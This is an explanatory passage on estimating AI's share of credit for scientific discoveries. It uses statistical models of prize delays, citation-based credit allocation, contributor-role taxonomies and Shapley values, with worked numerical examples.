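If discoveries arrive at random and each one's wait is independent of the others, the number of prizes by year T again follows a Poisson distribution. Seaman and colleagues describe the same model for deaths in an epidemic. The chance that at least one prize has come is 1 minus the chance of none:

P(first prize by T) = 1 − exp(−Λ(T))

Suppose, again for illustration, that F(u) = 0.01u, so that each discovery gains one percentage point of probability a year, and that the rate of discovery r is constant. The integral is then 0.005rT². The median wait is the time T at which the probability reaches one half, so 0.005rT² = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

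| Major discoveries a year | Median wait for first prize, in years | Range covering the middle 80% of cases | Chance of a prize within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 3.2 to 15.2 | 22% |
| 4 | 5.9 | 2.3 to 10.7 | 39% |
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.0 to 4.8 | 92% |

Because T is squared in the formula, the median wait is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate. Doubling the rate from 2 to 4 brings the first prize forward by about two and a half years, and multiplying it by ten brings it forward by less than six. The ranges are wide and overlap.

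The date of the first prize is therefore a very unreliable guide to the rate of discovery. If the prize came exactly five years after AI's first major discovery, that date would be almost as likely with 2 discoveries a year as with 20, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from 0.2 to about 30 a year. The first prize would also go to a discovery that was recognised unusually quickly. In this model, the winning discovery has on average waited half the time since AI's first major discovery, so about four years if the first prize comes at 8.3 years. If the share of discoveries that had won kept rising in the same straight line until it reached 100%, the average wait would be 50 years.

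The rate of discovery and the speed of the committees also appear in the formula only as a product, so four discoveries a year with F(u) = 0.01u give exactly the same probabilities as two a year with F(u) = 0.02u. An early first prize might therefore mean that AI is discovering more or that committees are acting sooner. To tell which, a forecaster also needs data from later prizes or an independent estimate of F.

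### Why F keeps changing

#### The queue for prizes

When the number of prizes is fixed, a discovery's chance of winning one depends on how many others are waiting, but the formulas leave this out. Physics committees have honoured about 1.3 achievements a year since 1972. Suppose major discoveries in physics had been arriving at the same rate, and AI then doubled the rate of discovery. The queue would grow by 1.3 discoveries a year. After ten years it would be 13 discoveries longer, and a committee that took them in order would need an extra ten years to reach a new one.

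A forecaster who kept using the old F would miss the change, because the committee would still honour 1.3 achievements a year, and dividing the same counts by the same F would give the same estimate as before AI. If a fivefold rise in discoveries made each one five times less likely to win in any given year, the median wait in the first-prize formula would not change.

Committees do not have to take candidates in the order they made their discoveries. The developers of the gene-editing tool CRISPR waited only eight years, according to Scientific American. If committees put the best candidates first, an outstanding AI discovery might win as quickly as before while lesser ones waited longer or dropped out. The forecaster would need one F for the few outstanding discoveries and a much lower one for the rest.

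A long queue of discoveries could be awaiting recognition even if great discoveries are becoming rarer. A commentary from Knight Science Journalism suggests that both may be true, because incremental discoveries have always outnumbered breakthroughs. A committee with few outstanding candidates might still have many good ones that are hard to rank.

Under a strict reading of the Nobel Foundation's rule on older work, a discovery whose importance had been obvious for decades could no longer win. More discoveries would therefore never win, which would lower the ceiling of F rather than lengthen the wait.

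#### Changing habits

Committees also change their minds about which discoveries deserve recognition. Szell, Ma and Sinatra (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity*, mapped 108 Nobel-winning papers by whether physicists, chemists or life scientists cited them, along with the 10,000 papers that had the most citations ten years after publication. They found 220 of the highly cited papers in a region with no Nobel-winning papers. The largest groups there were AI and network science, with 16 papers each, and another 10 papers were on quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size.

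Neural networks won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. A forecaster who had estimated F for AI research in 2018 from past prizes would have put it at zero for every age. Schwichtenberg considers the 2024 prize a sign that the committee could not find enough good physics. It could equally be a sign that the committee had broadened its idea of physics, in which case F rose for a whole class of work at once. Many old discoveries in that class would then win prizes within a short period, and a forecaster using the earlier F would mistake this for an increase in the rate of discovery.

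F also depends on the mix of discoveries. Schindler found that committees took more than twice as long to reward unpredicted phenomena as predicted ones, so F for physics averages over at least two kinds of work. If AI mostly produces predictions for experimenters to test, or mostly finds unexplained patterns in data, the historical average will not fit its discoveries.

#### Discoveries that never win

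Some major discoveries never win a prize. The discoverers may die first, as Zanvil Cohn did, or the field may have no suitable prize. Researchers cannot tell from the list of winners how many such discoveries there are. Seaman and colleagues show this with an equation in which the unknown share cancels out. If the data cannot include the longest real lags, the observed lags fit equally well whether F eventually reaches 100% or 0.1%. Researchers can then estimate only the shape of F and need other evidence for its height.

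Fitting a smooth curve to the known lags and extending it gives a height, but Seaman and colleagues warn that a good fit over the observed range is no evidence about longer lags. Some cases may belong to a separate, slower group, which in their example is patients whom doctors keep alive on ventilators for a long time. Among Nobel laureates, the slower group would include Syukuro Manabe, whose climate modelling from the 1960s won the physics prize in 2021, according to Scientific American. A curve fitted to the first few prizes for AI's discoveries would contain no information about such slow cases.

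The table below applies each change separately to the illustrative figures used earlier. The baseline is F(u) = 0.01u, and the last column is based on AI making four discoveries a year.

| Situation | F(5) | Most discoveries compatible with no prize, if all are five years old | Median wait for first prize, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.05 | 60 | 5.9 |
| A longer queue halves each discovery's chance | 0.025 | 120 | 8.3 |
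| Committees move twice as fast | 0.10 | 30 | 4.2 |
| Three quarters of discoveries never win | 0.0125 | 240 | 11.8 |

AI makes the same number of discoveries in all four rows, yet the median wait varies almost threefold.

Comparing AI's discoveries with human discoveries from the same year can reduce the problem. If committees treat the two alike, F is the same for both and cancels out, so AI's share of the prizes for that year's discoveries estimates its share of the discoveries themselves, however long recognition takes. The comparison fails if AI's discoveries are concentrated in fields where results are easier to confirm. It also requires deciding which discoveries were AI's.

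### What epidemiologists do differently

Disease surveillance has the same gap between an event and its appearance in the records. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) reviews methods from insurance and epidemiology for estimating events, such as infections or accidents, that are discovered only through a later event. In these cases, the number of events known so far is lower than the true total, and the delays observed so far are shorter on average than the true delays.

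The correction works well if delays are short and steady. In one analysis of COVID-19 reports in New York City, officials had received reports of 456 cases diagnosed on 21 September 2020 by 26 September. About 87% of cases were reported within five days, so the estimated total was 456 ÷ 0.87, or 524. The eventual total was 513. With F(5) = 0.87, the correction adds 15% to the count. For discoveries with F(5) = 0.05, it multiplies the count by 20, and any error in F has a much larger effect on the estimate.

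Even in New York, F changed within months. Earlier that summer, only 65% of cases arrived within five days, and a forecaster who used that figure in September would have estimated about 700 cases. Tariq and colleagues deal with such changes by estimating F only from recent data, such as the last several weeks of an Ebola outbreak, and they check the result against the count eight weeks later. This is harder to do for physics prizes, because a ten-year window contains only about 13 achievements and checking an estimate would take several decades, by which time the committee would have many new members.

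HIV is a closer match, because years pass between infection and AIDS. Early in the epidemic, researchers had counts of AIDS cases but not of HIV infections. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* describes how Brookmeyer and colleagues estimated past infections from AIDS diagnoses, using the same kind of integral as the first-prize formula, with infections in place of discoveries and diagnoses in place of prizes. This method needs a good estimate of the delay, which researchers could get from blood transfusion patients, whose infection dates were known.

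*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes two ways of measuring a delay. A researcher can start from first events in the same period and follow them forward, or start from second events and look back. Becattini and colleagues looked back, which avoids right truncation, but the average delay then depends on whether the number of first events was rising or falling.

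The effect can be large. Imagine that half of all discoveries win a prize after 10 years and half after 40, so the true average lag is 25 years. If the number of discoveries doubles every decade, each year's winners include eight 10-year-old discoveries for every 40-year-old one, and their average lag is 13 years. If the number halves every decade, the average is 37 years, even though the committees are equally quick in both cases. The example lets the number of prizes rise and fall with the number of discoveries, which the Nobel rules do not allow. Still, a shortage of new discoveries could lengthen the observed lags without any change in F.

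Charniga and colleagues recommend following events forward and then correcting for truncation. They caution that their preferred method estimated delays poorly in simulations with very rapid growth and long delays. If AI's contributions grow as fast as its developers expect, forecasters who rely on prizes will face the same combination of rapid growth and long delays.

Researchers could avoid truncation by drawing up the list of discoveries before anyone wins. Each year, a panel of specialists could record the results it judged to be major, and researchers could then follow all of them, including those that never won. The data would still be incomplete, but statisticians would know which discoveries were waiting and for how long, and standard survival methods handle such right-censored data well. Because the never-recognised discoveries would stay in the count, researchers could estimate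 the height of F as well as its shape. The panel would need to fix its criteria in advance and record AI's part in each result at the time, since few of the people involved would remember it accurately decades later.

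## How science divides credit within teams

Scientists outside a team decide most of the credit for its work by citing it, naming an effect after someone or nominating someone for a prize. Few of them know what happened in the laboratory, so the credit may not match what each member did, even when everyone on the team remembers. Estimates of AI's part in a discovery that rely on citations or prizes will also reflect these outsiders' habits.

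### Recognition as payment

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described recognition by other scientists as the main reward for scientific work. He had used the same idea in the 1950s to explain why scientists fight so hard over priority, the claim to have been first. A scientist who publishes a discovery gives it away and keeps only the reputation for having made it.

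Recognition seems to affect scientists' careers. Merton cites research by Barney Glaser, who found that scientists need some recognition to keep their careers stable, and by Harriet Zuckerman and others, who found that scientists recognised early were more productive later. An AI model has no career, but recognition for it may be very valuable to the company that sells it.

Merton thought that any system with a fixed number of honours would leave out people who deserved them. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Descartes, Molière and Rousseau never held one, so Merton said that excluded people like them occupied a "41st chair". People in the Nobel Prize's 41st chair include Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, and Oswald Avery, who showed that genes are made of DNA. Merton thought prizes rarely went to poor work.

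The Matthew effect is a bias in which famous scientists get too much credit for a given contribution and unknown ones get too little. Merton named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. Most of the evidence came from Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. One physicist told her that on joint papers "the man who's best known gets more credit". A chemist said readers who saw the chemist's name on a paper tended to forget the other names.

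Some laureates tried to avoid getting too much credit for joint papers by leaving their names off or listing a junior colleague first. One doubted that this helped, because readers credited the laureate with the whole paper even when the laureate's name came last. The junior author's best remedy was to do good independent work afterwards, which led people to think better of the earlier collaboration too.

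The laureates' testimony is more believable than the same complaint from those who lost credit, because the laureates were describing a bias in their own favour. But interviews can't establish that the famous and unknown authors had contributed equally, so they are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

Merton also noted that a famous coauthor could get a student's paper read when it might otherwise have gone unnoticed, though the student lost some of the credit to that coauthor. A typical chemist read only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals.

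The Matthew effect also appears in multiple discoveries, when people independently reach the same result at about the same time. Optogenetics, the subject of the 2026 medicine prize, may be an example. According to Scientific American's *He May Have Invented One of Neuroscience's Biggest Advances*, Zhuo-Hua Pan of Wayne State University used an algal protein in February 2004 to make nerve cells from the retina respond to light. Edward Boyden, who was finishing graduate school at Stanford, did the same with brain cells that August, working with Karl Deisseroth.

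Pan sent a paper to *Nature* in November 2004. Its editors suggested *Nature Neuroscience*, which rejected the paper, and the *Journal of Neuroscience* then rejected it too. In August 2005 *Nature Neuroscience* published Boyden and Deisseroth's paper. Pan's appeared in April 2006, after three other groups had published, and other scientists paid it little attention.

Diana Crane, whose research Merton cites, had found that productive scientists at a major university won recognition more often than equally productive ones at a lesser university. Pan thought that working at Wayne State might have been a disadvantage but said there was no way to prove it. The journal's editor gave a different reason, telling Pan that the Stanford group had presented a new technology while he had presented a scientific finding. The rejected paper did concentrate on restoring sight. The Stanford experiment also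 controlled the cells with millisecond precision, but Pan's went further in one respect, because it worked in the eyes of living rats.

### Students and technicians

Boyden also did not share the 2026 Nobel. Welborn (2026), in *Another Nobel Prize, Another Controversy*, reposts an article by Michael Aaron Cody about the omission. Boyden had pursued the idea for years and performed the successful experiment, and critics complained that the committee had rewarded the senior collaborator and overlooked the student. Cody says Boyden's contribution is well documented but that nobody has established whether academic rank explains the omission.

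The committee could have had a simpler reason, since Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel had discovered the protein, and they and Deisseroth already filled the three places. Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026) quotes the official press release, which credits Deisseroth with turning the protein into a light-controlled switch. Other juries chose differently. The 2013 Brain Prize for optogenetics went to six people, including Boyden. Wiley Industry News' *Horwitz Prize for foundational work on optogenetics* reports that the prize went to Deisseroth, Hegemann and Gero Miesenböck, who had made nerve cells sensitive to light by a more complicated method before 2004.

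Jocelyn Bell Burnell is the best-known student to be left out of a Nobel Prize. In 1967, as Antony Hewish's student, she found the first pulsar, a spinning star that sends out regular radio pulses (Macho Stadler, 2022, *Jocelyn Bell*). Hewish shared the 1974 physics prize with another astronomer, Martin Ryle. Bell Burnell said in 1977 that research students should win Nobel Prizes only in very exceptional cases and that hers was not one.

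Gender, as well as rank, may bias how credit is divided. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, Rossiter (1993) collected so many examples of women whom colleagues ignored or denied credit that she proposed the term "Matilda effect", after the suffragist Matilda J. Gage, as a counterpart to Merton's "Matthew effect". The physicist Lise Meitner worked with the chemist Otto Hahn for three decades and helped to explain nuclear fission, for which Hahn alone received the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

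Papers often leave technicians off the author list. Vivien Thomas, a laboratory technician at Johns Hopkins University, used dogs to develop the operation that the surgeon Alfred Blalock first performed on a child with a malformed heart in 1944. The paper announcing the operation did not list Thomas as an author. In 1954, Blalock, the cardiologist Helen Taussig and another surgeon received Lasker Awards for heart surgery.

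An AI system that does an essential part of the work today is in much the same position as Thomas was. It may appear in the methods section or the acknowledgements, and outsiders have to guess how much it did. Bell Burnell and Boyden were at least listed as authors, so researchers can estimate their credit from citations.

### Estimating credit from citations

Older methods of dividing credit look only at the author list. Some give every author full credit, which inflates the totals of people in large teams, and some divide it equally, which gives too little to whoever led the work. Others go by the order of names, but the order means different things in different fields. Particle physicists, for example, list authors alphabetically.

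Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, proposed inferring how credit is divided among coauthors from how other scientists cite their work. They collect every later paper that cites a target paper, then list all the papers those later papers cite, including the target. Each listed paper's weight, called its co-citation strength, is the number of later papers that cite it together with the target. The target's own weight is its citation count.

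Next, they divide each listed paper equally among its own authors. The only author of a paper holds all of it, each of two authors holds half, and someone who did not work on it holds nothing. To find the credit of author i of the target paper, they multiply the author's fraction of each paper by that paper's weight and add up the results:

c(i) = Σ A(i, j) × s(j), summed over all listed papers j

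Here A(i, j) is author i's fraction of paper j, and s(j) is the co-citation strength of paper j. An author's credit share is their total divided by the sum of the totals for all the target paper's authors. It is the fraction of the target paper's recognition that the method assigns to that author.

The citing papers also define the topic. If one author is famous for unrelated work, few papers will cite that work alongside the target, so it will barely affect the result. Shen and Barabási give two extreme examples. In the first, one of two authors has several other papers on the topic and gets a share of 0.75, while the other has none and gets 0.25. In the second, the two have published everything on the topic together, and each gets 0.5.

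#### A human author and an AI co-author

Suppose a journal accepts a paper with two listed authors, a mathematician and an AI model, and ten later papers cite it. The mathematician has two earlier papers in the field, one written with a colleague. The model has no other papers.

| Paper | Later papers citing it with the target | Mathematician's fraction | Model's fraction | Mathematician's credit | Model's credit |
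|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target paper | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mathematician's solo paper | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Mathematician's paper with a colleague | 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 13 | 5 |

The mathematician's share is 13/18, or 72%, and the model's is 28%. The calculation doesn't depend on what each of them contributed, so the model would get 28% whether it had found the whole proof or only corrected the grammar.

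Now suppose that other mathematicians have listed the same model as an author on 20 papers in the field, each with two human co-authors, and that three of the ten later papers cite each of these along with the target. The model gets a third of the credit for each, so it gains 20 × 3 × 1/3 = 20 units. Its total rises to 25, against the mathematician's 13, and its share of the target paper becomes 66%. The model has overtaken its co-author because other people listed it on other papers, although the work behind the target paper has not changed.

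Human scientists also get credit for a paper because of their other papers, and those papers are usually some evidence of their skills. A researcher with 20 good papers in a field is more likely than a newcomer to have led the next one. But the number of papers that list a widely used AI model mostly reflects how many people use it and whether they list it.

Who gets most of the credit also depends on whether a database treats successive versions of a model as the same author. Companies replace their models every few months, so those 20 papers might list four versions, with five papers each. If the database treated the versions as separate authors, the version on the target paper would gain only 5 units from its other papers, for a total of 10 and a 43% share, and the mathematician would again come first.

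### How well the shares match the prizes

Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 prize-winning papers with more than one author, from the physics prizes of 1995 to 2013, the chemistry prizes of 1998 to 2013 and the medicine prizes of 2006 to 2013. They calculated each author's share of credit for the year before the award, to avoid the influence of the prize itself. The method matched the committee if a paper's only laureate had the largest share, or if its two laureates had the two largest shares. It did so on 51 papers, or 81%. Including single-author papers, on which no method could fail, raised the figure to 86%.

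Some matches are clear. Albert Fert, who shared the 2007 physics prize, was the third of nine authors on the winning paper and had 24% of the credit, about twice as much as any of his co-authors. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov, who won in 2010 for graphene, had about 25% and 24%, while the next highest of their six co-authors had 11%. Others are narrow. Serge Haroche, a 2012 laureate, had 23.6% in one citation database, ahead of a colleague with 21.2%. In a smaller database, he led a different colleague by only 21.1% to 20.9%.

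Two of the 12 misses came from the 2011 physics prize, for the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Two rival teams made the discovery, and the astronomer Alex Filippenko was an author on both winning papers. Filippenko led neither project but ranked first for credit on both papers, because later papers cited them together and so each one added to Filippenko's credit on the other. The laureates had the next largest shares.

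The method also missed Steven Chu, who shared the 1997 physics prize for cooling atoms with lasers. It gave the most credit for the prize-winning 1985 paper to his co-author Arthur Ashkin, who had pioneered the use of light to trap particles. Just after publication, Ashkin had virtually all the credit and Chu, who was new to the area, had almost none. Chu's share grew as he published more, while Ashkin stopped publishing after 1986. When Shen and Barabási counted only papers published after 1985, Chu came first.

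Both answers have some merit. Ashkin's earlier work had made the experiment possible, and the Nobel committee recognised that work with half of the 2018 physics prize, when he was 96. Chu had less of a record in 1985, but that is little evidence of who did more on that paper. An AI model that joined an established group would also start with less of a record than its colleagues, and it would gain credit only if its later papers listed it as an author.

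Shen and Barabási also ran the method on the 1968 paper that announced the pulsar, though it was not part of their main test. Hewish received 25% of the credit and Bell Burnell, the second of five authors, received 18.9%, which is less than an equal split and slightly less than the third author's share. They concluded that the Nobel committee's choice agreed with how scientists perceived the credit, but they also mention that some scientists call the award the "No-Bell" prize because they think she should have shared it. Citations and considered opinion can evidently disagree, and the method uses only citations.

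Shen and Barabási's method also ignores priority, meaning who published first. They used it to compare people who had not written together, the six theorists behind the 1964 theory that won Higgs and Englert the Nobel Prize. Higgs received the most credit, followed by Tom Kibble and then Englert. Shen and Barabási say that the committee departed from the community's view by passing over Kibble. But Englert and his colleague Robert Brout had published first, and Kibble's paper with two others came out after Higgs's. By Merton's account of priority, a committee would reward exactly that difference.

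A score of 81% is therefore good evidence that Nobel committees and citing scientists tend to favour the same people. It doesn't show that either group is right about who did the work, because both may favour people with an established record. The prize also affects later citations. Shen and Barabási compared laureates' credit shares in the three years before and after an award and found that most laureates gained on their co-authors, especially in physics. Credit shares measured after a prize therefore partly reflect the prize itself.

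Shen and Barabási write that their method captures the community's perception of each person's contribution, not the person's precise role, and they warn against using it alone to divide credit. They suggest that co-authors might describe the contributions very differently in letters. They also point out that the method puts young scientists at a disadvantage, however important their work, because citations take years to accumulate.

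### Larger teams, fewer names

The Nobel rules fixed the number of winners while the teams kept growing. Yang, Ginther and Wu (2025), in *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, examined 683 papers that 432 laureates had cited in their award speeches, for prizes up to 2016. At the start of the twentieth century these papers had an average of 1.5 authors, and by 2016 the average was 4.5. The average number of laureates on each paper stayed at about 1.1. The share of authors who did not win therefore rose from 27% to 76%. (The introduction to their paper gives 36% and 89%, but those figures do not fit the averages.)

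The average number of authors on prize-winning papers grew from 1.3 to 6.2 in physics and from 1.3 to 5.2 in medicine, but only from 2.0 to 2.8 in chemistry. Some papers have far more authors, such as the one on the first detection of gravitational waves, which about 1,000 people signed. Three of them won the 2017 physics prize.

An author without a prize may have been treated fairly, since some co-authors do very little. To find out whether credit follows work, Yang and colleagues needed a measure of work that did not come from citations. They used LaTeX, the typesetting system in which many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists write papers. Authors often define their own shortcuts, called macros, and reuse them for years. If a paper contained a macro that one of its authors had used before, Yang and colleagues took it as a sign that this author had helped write the paper.

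One study estimated each author's contribution to a paper from the macros in its source files. In a two-author paper from 2011, it traced 8 macros to one author and 40 to the other, which gives contribution shares of 1/6 and 5/6. The study collected the source files of 1.6 million papers and could estimate contributions for about 731,000 of them. When checked against 469 self-reported contributions, 87% of the contributors that the method identified were correct, and it found 71% of the real ones.

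Yang and colleagues then used Shen and Barabási's method to calculate credit shares, and had measures of both work and credit for about 181,000 papers. On papers with two authors, the first author did 0.2% more of the work than the last and received 8% less of the credit. On papers with six authors, the first author did 42% more of the work than the last and received 13% less of the credit. First authors are often junior, and last authors often head laboratories.

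They also modelled each author's chance of having the largest credit share on a paper. Being the main contributor raised that chance, but having 11 years of research experience instead of none raised it more, and the advantage of experience grew with team size. Contribution hardly changed with experience.

The result agrees with Merton, but part of it follows from how the researchers measured credit. Shen and Barabási's method adds credit from an author's other papers, and experienced scientists have more of those, so a strong effect of experience was close to guaranteed. Team size reduced an author's chance of ranking first for credit more than any other factor, but even if credit were random, an author would rank first half the time on a two-person paper and a seventh of the time on a seven-person one. The gap between work and credit on the same paper is better evidence, because it does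 not depend on the number of coauthors.

Macros are a flawed measure of work because they show only who wrote the text, and a laboratory head may have supplied the idea, the method and the money without writing any of it. Macros will also become less useful as language models draft more papers, because a macro that a model introduces could match the habits of a person who did not write that passage, or match no one's habits.

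### Lists of contributor roles

Many journals ask authors to report who did what when they submit a paper, using a standard list of 14 roles called CRediT (Contributor Roles Taxonomy). Liz Allen and colleagues presented the idea in *Nature* in 2014, and the taxonomy became an American national standard in 2022. The roles cover ideas (conceptualization and methodology), the research itself (investigation, formal analysis, software, validation, data curation and visualization), writing (the original draft, and review and editing) and support (supervision, project administration, funding acquisition and resources). One person can have several roles, and several people can share one. Authors can also choose to mark each person's part in a role as lead, equal or supporting.

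With the list, readers no longer need to know whether the last author in a given field is the head of the laboratory or the person who did least. They can see who wrote the analysis code, and because every journal uses the same terms, researchers can compare thousands of papers by computer. A journal could also use the roles for people who are not authors, which would have given Thomas a place on the record.

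But the roles describe kinds of work without measuring their value. Two people can both appear under "investigation" when one ran the decisive experiment and the other repeated a routine measurement. If six people appear under "conceptualization", readers can't tell from the list whose idea it was. Authors fill in the list themselves, so a senior author who takes too much credit in conversation can do the same on the form, and journals can rarely check.

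A contribution list also covers only one paper, while prizes honour discoveries that may take a dozen papers from rival groups. CRediT would have recorded that Boyden did the August 2004 experiment, but not how that experiment compared with Pan's or with the discovery of the protein. CRediT's designers had human contributors in mind, and researchers have since proposed versions that include AI.

Yang and colleagues doubt that even accurate contribution statements can correct the bias, because scientists have limited attention and memory and will still remember one or two names per discovery. Boyden's case supports this view, since his contribution was on record for years before the committee made its choice.

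If the pulsar team had filled in a CRediT form in 1968, it would probably have listed Hewish under conceptualization, supervision and funding, and Bell under investigation and formal analysis. The form would have shown the Nobel committee that Bell had examined the recordings, but not whether noticing a faint, odd signal in them mattered more than designing the telescope that picked it up. To settle that, someone has to judge what would have happened without each of them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's reward, makes this kind of comparison explicit.

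## Estimating AI's share of a single discovery

Researchers can estimate an AI system's share of a discovery by describing what the system did, using a scale or a list of roles, or by estimating how much less likely or how much later the discovery would have been without it (its counterfactual contribution). Most published schemes are descriptive because a description needs only an honest account of the work.

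### Describing the AI's role

If a journal asks only whether authors used AI, a team that had a chatbot correct its grammar gives the same answer as a team that got its hypothesis from AI. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi's position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes replacing this yes-or-no question with four levels, each with its own form of credit.

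| Level | Autonomy | What the AI contributes | Credit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | None | Computations that people specify | Citation or mention in the methods section | AlphaFold predicting a protein's structure |
| Assistant | Low: it suggests and people decide | Candidates, or a selection of them | Acknowledgement with details of the model | A chatbot used for brainstorming |
| Collaborator | Medium: people validate its work | Hypotheses and experimental designs | A structured statement of the AI's contribution | AI "co-scientists" |
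| Autonomous discoverer | High: it does the research from start to finish | The core findings | A mandatory AI contributor section and a statement of which people are accountable | Autonomous laboratories |

Caparelli Piochi considers the step from assistant to collaborator the most important one, because the AI then supplies part of the thinking. An AI at a low level can still have a large effect. AlphaFold, for example, counts as a tool, yet its developers won a Nobel Prize for it.

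Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, keep the 14 CRediT roles and add a column for AI. In their version, CRediT-AIR, authors rate the AI's involvement in each role from 0 (none) to 5 (the AI worked largely on its own). A 3 means the AI contributed substantially alongside extensive human work. Bianchini and Coroama rated their own paper, which they wrote with help from ChatGPT and Claude. They gave AI a 0 for supervision and funding, a 2 for conceptualization and a 3 for the first draft. Its highest ratings were for software, data curation and visualization.

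*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)* (Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy for research and publishing that covers only the tasks people hand over to AI. Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT* explains that authors state the stage of research, the AI's role at that stage, how they used the output and which version of the AI they used. Responsibility always stays with the human authors. In a typical declaration, *SMARTHEP* (2026), a paper about a network that trains doctoral students in physics, reports that proofreading, summarising and adjusting tone were delegated to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

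A description of a mathematical result should also include whether anyone has checked the proof, because an unchecked proof is worth much less than a checked one. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) grade AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data, on five separate scales.

| Scale | Subject | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| F | Origin of the problem | 0: people; 1: people, with the AI changing its direction; 2: the AI |
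| S | How people worked with the AI on the solution | 0: a direct prompt; 1: an extended exchange; 2: an automated search or a team of agents |
| A | Checking of the reasoning | 0: incomplete; 1: by the authors or collaborators; 2: by an independent expert; 3: by a proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs |
| N | Certification of any calculation the proof relies on | 0: none needed; 1: ordinary numerical evidence; 2: a rigorous certificate; 3: a certificate that others reran or a proof assistant checked |
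| T | Writing of the explanation | 0: mainly the AI; 1: the authors, revising an AI draft; 2: people |

#### One result under four schemes

Tian's own work on regenerating codes makes a good test case. These codes spread a file over several servers so that the remaining servers can rebuild the contents of one that fails. Storing more on each server can reduce the data sent during a repair, and Tian worked out the exact trade-off for one system of six servers and another of seven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed a key argument and searched for the inequalities needed. With further prompting, it produced another argument, exact certificates, a program to verify them and a first draft of the paper. Tian chose the problem, guided the work, checked the reasoning, tested the program and revised the text.

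Tian and Narayanan grade the result F-0, S-1, A-1, N-2 and T-1. The other classifications in the table are inferences from the same account.

| Scheme | Classification | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels | Collaborator | That the AI's part varied greatly between stages |
| CRediT-AIR | About 1 for conceptualization, 2 for validation, and 4 for formal analysis, software and the first draft | Which of these roles mattered most |
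| GAIDeT | A list of delegated tasks, including developing the proof, writing code and drafting | How much of each task the AI did |
| Information-theory grades | F-0, S-1, A-1, N-2, T-1 | Whether the AI's ideas were harder to find than Tian's |

The four levels are hard to apply because they are defined as if autonomy, intellectual contribution and the opacity of the AI's reasoning all increase together. GPT-6 Astra worked under guidance, like a collaborator, but supplied much of the core finding, like an autonomous discoverer. Tian could also check every step of its reasoning. CRediT-AIR can show this uneven pattern, but a reader who wanted one number would have to decide how to weigh a 4 for formal analysis against a 1 for conceptualization.

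Tian and Narayanan advise against splitting a discovery between people and AI by percentage. They point out that time spent, length of text, number of proof steps and originality would all give different answers. The contributions also depend on each other. A person's simplification of a problem may make an AI's lemma possible, and that lemma may let the person finish the proof. A lemma's length doesn't show how important it is, since a short one can remove the main obstacle to a theorem.

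Like CRediT, lists of tasks for AI record the kind of work and not its value. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that delegating the same task can be routine in one paper and decisive in another. Having an AI sort microscope images is routine if it just saves a student time, but it is much of the science if the paper's main claim is that the images fall into two groups. The AI could get a 4 for formal analysis in both papers, so to tell them apart, a reader has to ask what each paper would have been without the AI.

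### What would have happened without the AI

King includes this question in a test for credit. An AI deserves substantive credit if it produced the essential new hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation, and if its contribution was one "without which the discovery would probably not have occurred". This last, counterfactual condition would be too broad on its own, since the laboratory's electricity supply would also meet it, so King also requires an intellectual contribution.

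Suppose that a mathematician has a 0.1 chance of proving a theorem alone, an AI has a 0.2 chance alone, and the two have a 0.7 chance together. They work together and succeed. If the pair would also have found any proof that either could have found alone, the chance that the mathematician would have succeeded without the AI is 0.1/0.7, or 14%, and the chance that the AI would have succeeded without the mathematician is 0.2/0.7, or 29%. Both meet the counterfactual condition, because the discovery would probably not have occurred if either had been absent. The test does not determine how to divide the credit between them.

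A simple way to divide the credit is to measure how much the team's chance of success would fall without each member. Without the mathematician, the chance falls from 0.7 to 0.2, a loss of 0.5. Without the AI, it falls to 0.1, a loss of 0.6. These losses add up to 1.1, which is more than the 0.7 the team had to share. The excess arises because working together raised the chance by 0.4 above the sum of what the two could do separately, and this method credits each of them with all of that gain.

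The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, avoids the double counting. It imagines the members joining the team one at a time, credits each with what they add on joining, and averages over all possible orders. For contributor i in a team of n,

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is any group without i, s is the number of members in S, v(S) is the group's chance of success, and the sum covers every such group. With two members in total, there are only two orders to consider.

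| Order of joining | Mathematician adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician first | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| AI first | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The shares add up to 0.7, as they should. The AI gets 57% of the credit and the mathematician 43%.

The hard part is choosing the inputs. "AI alone" could mean an AI that someone has given the problem to, or an AI that nobody has asked to do anything. The second would prove nothing, so its chance of success would be 0 instead of 0.2. The mathematician's share then becomes (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4 and the AI's becomes (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, which reverses the ranking. Whoever computes the shares can therefore change the ranking by deciding whether posing the problem counts as part of the mathematician's contribution.

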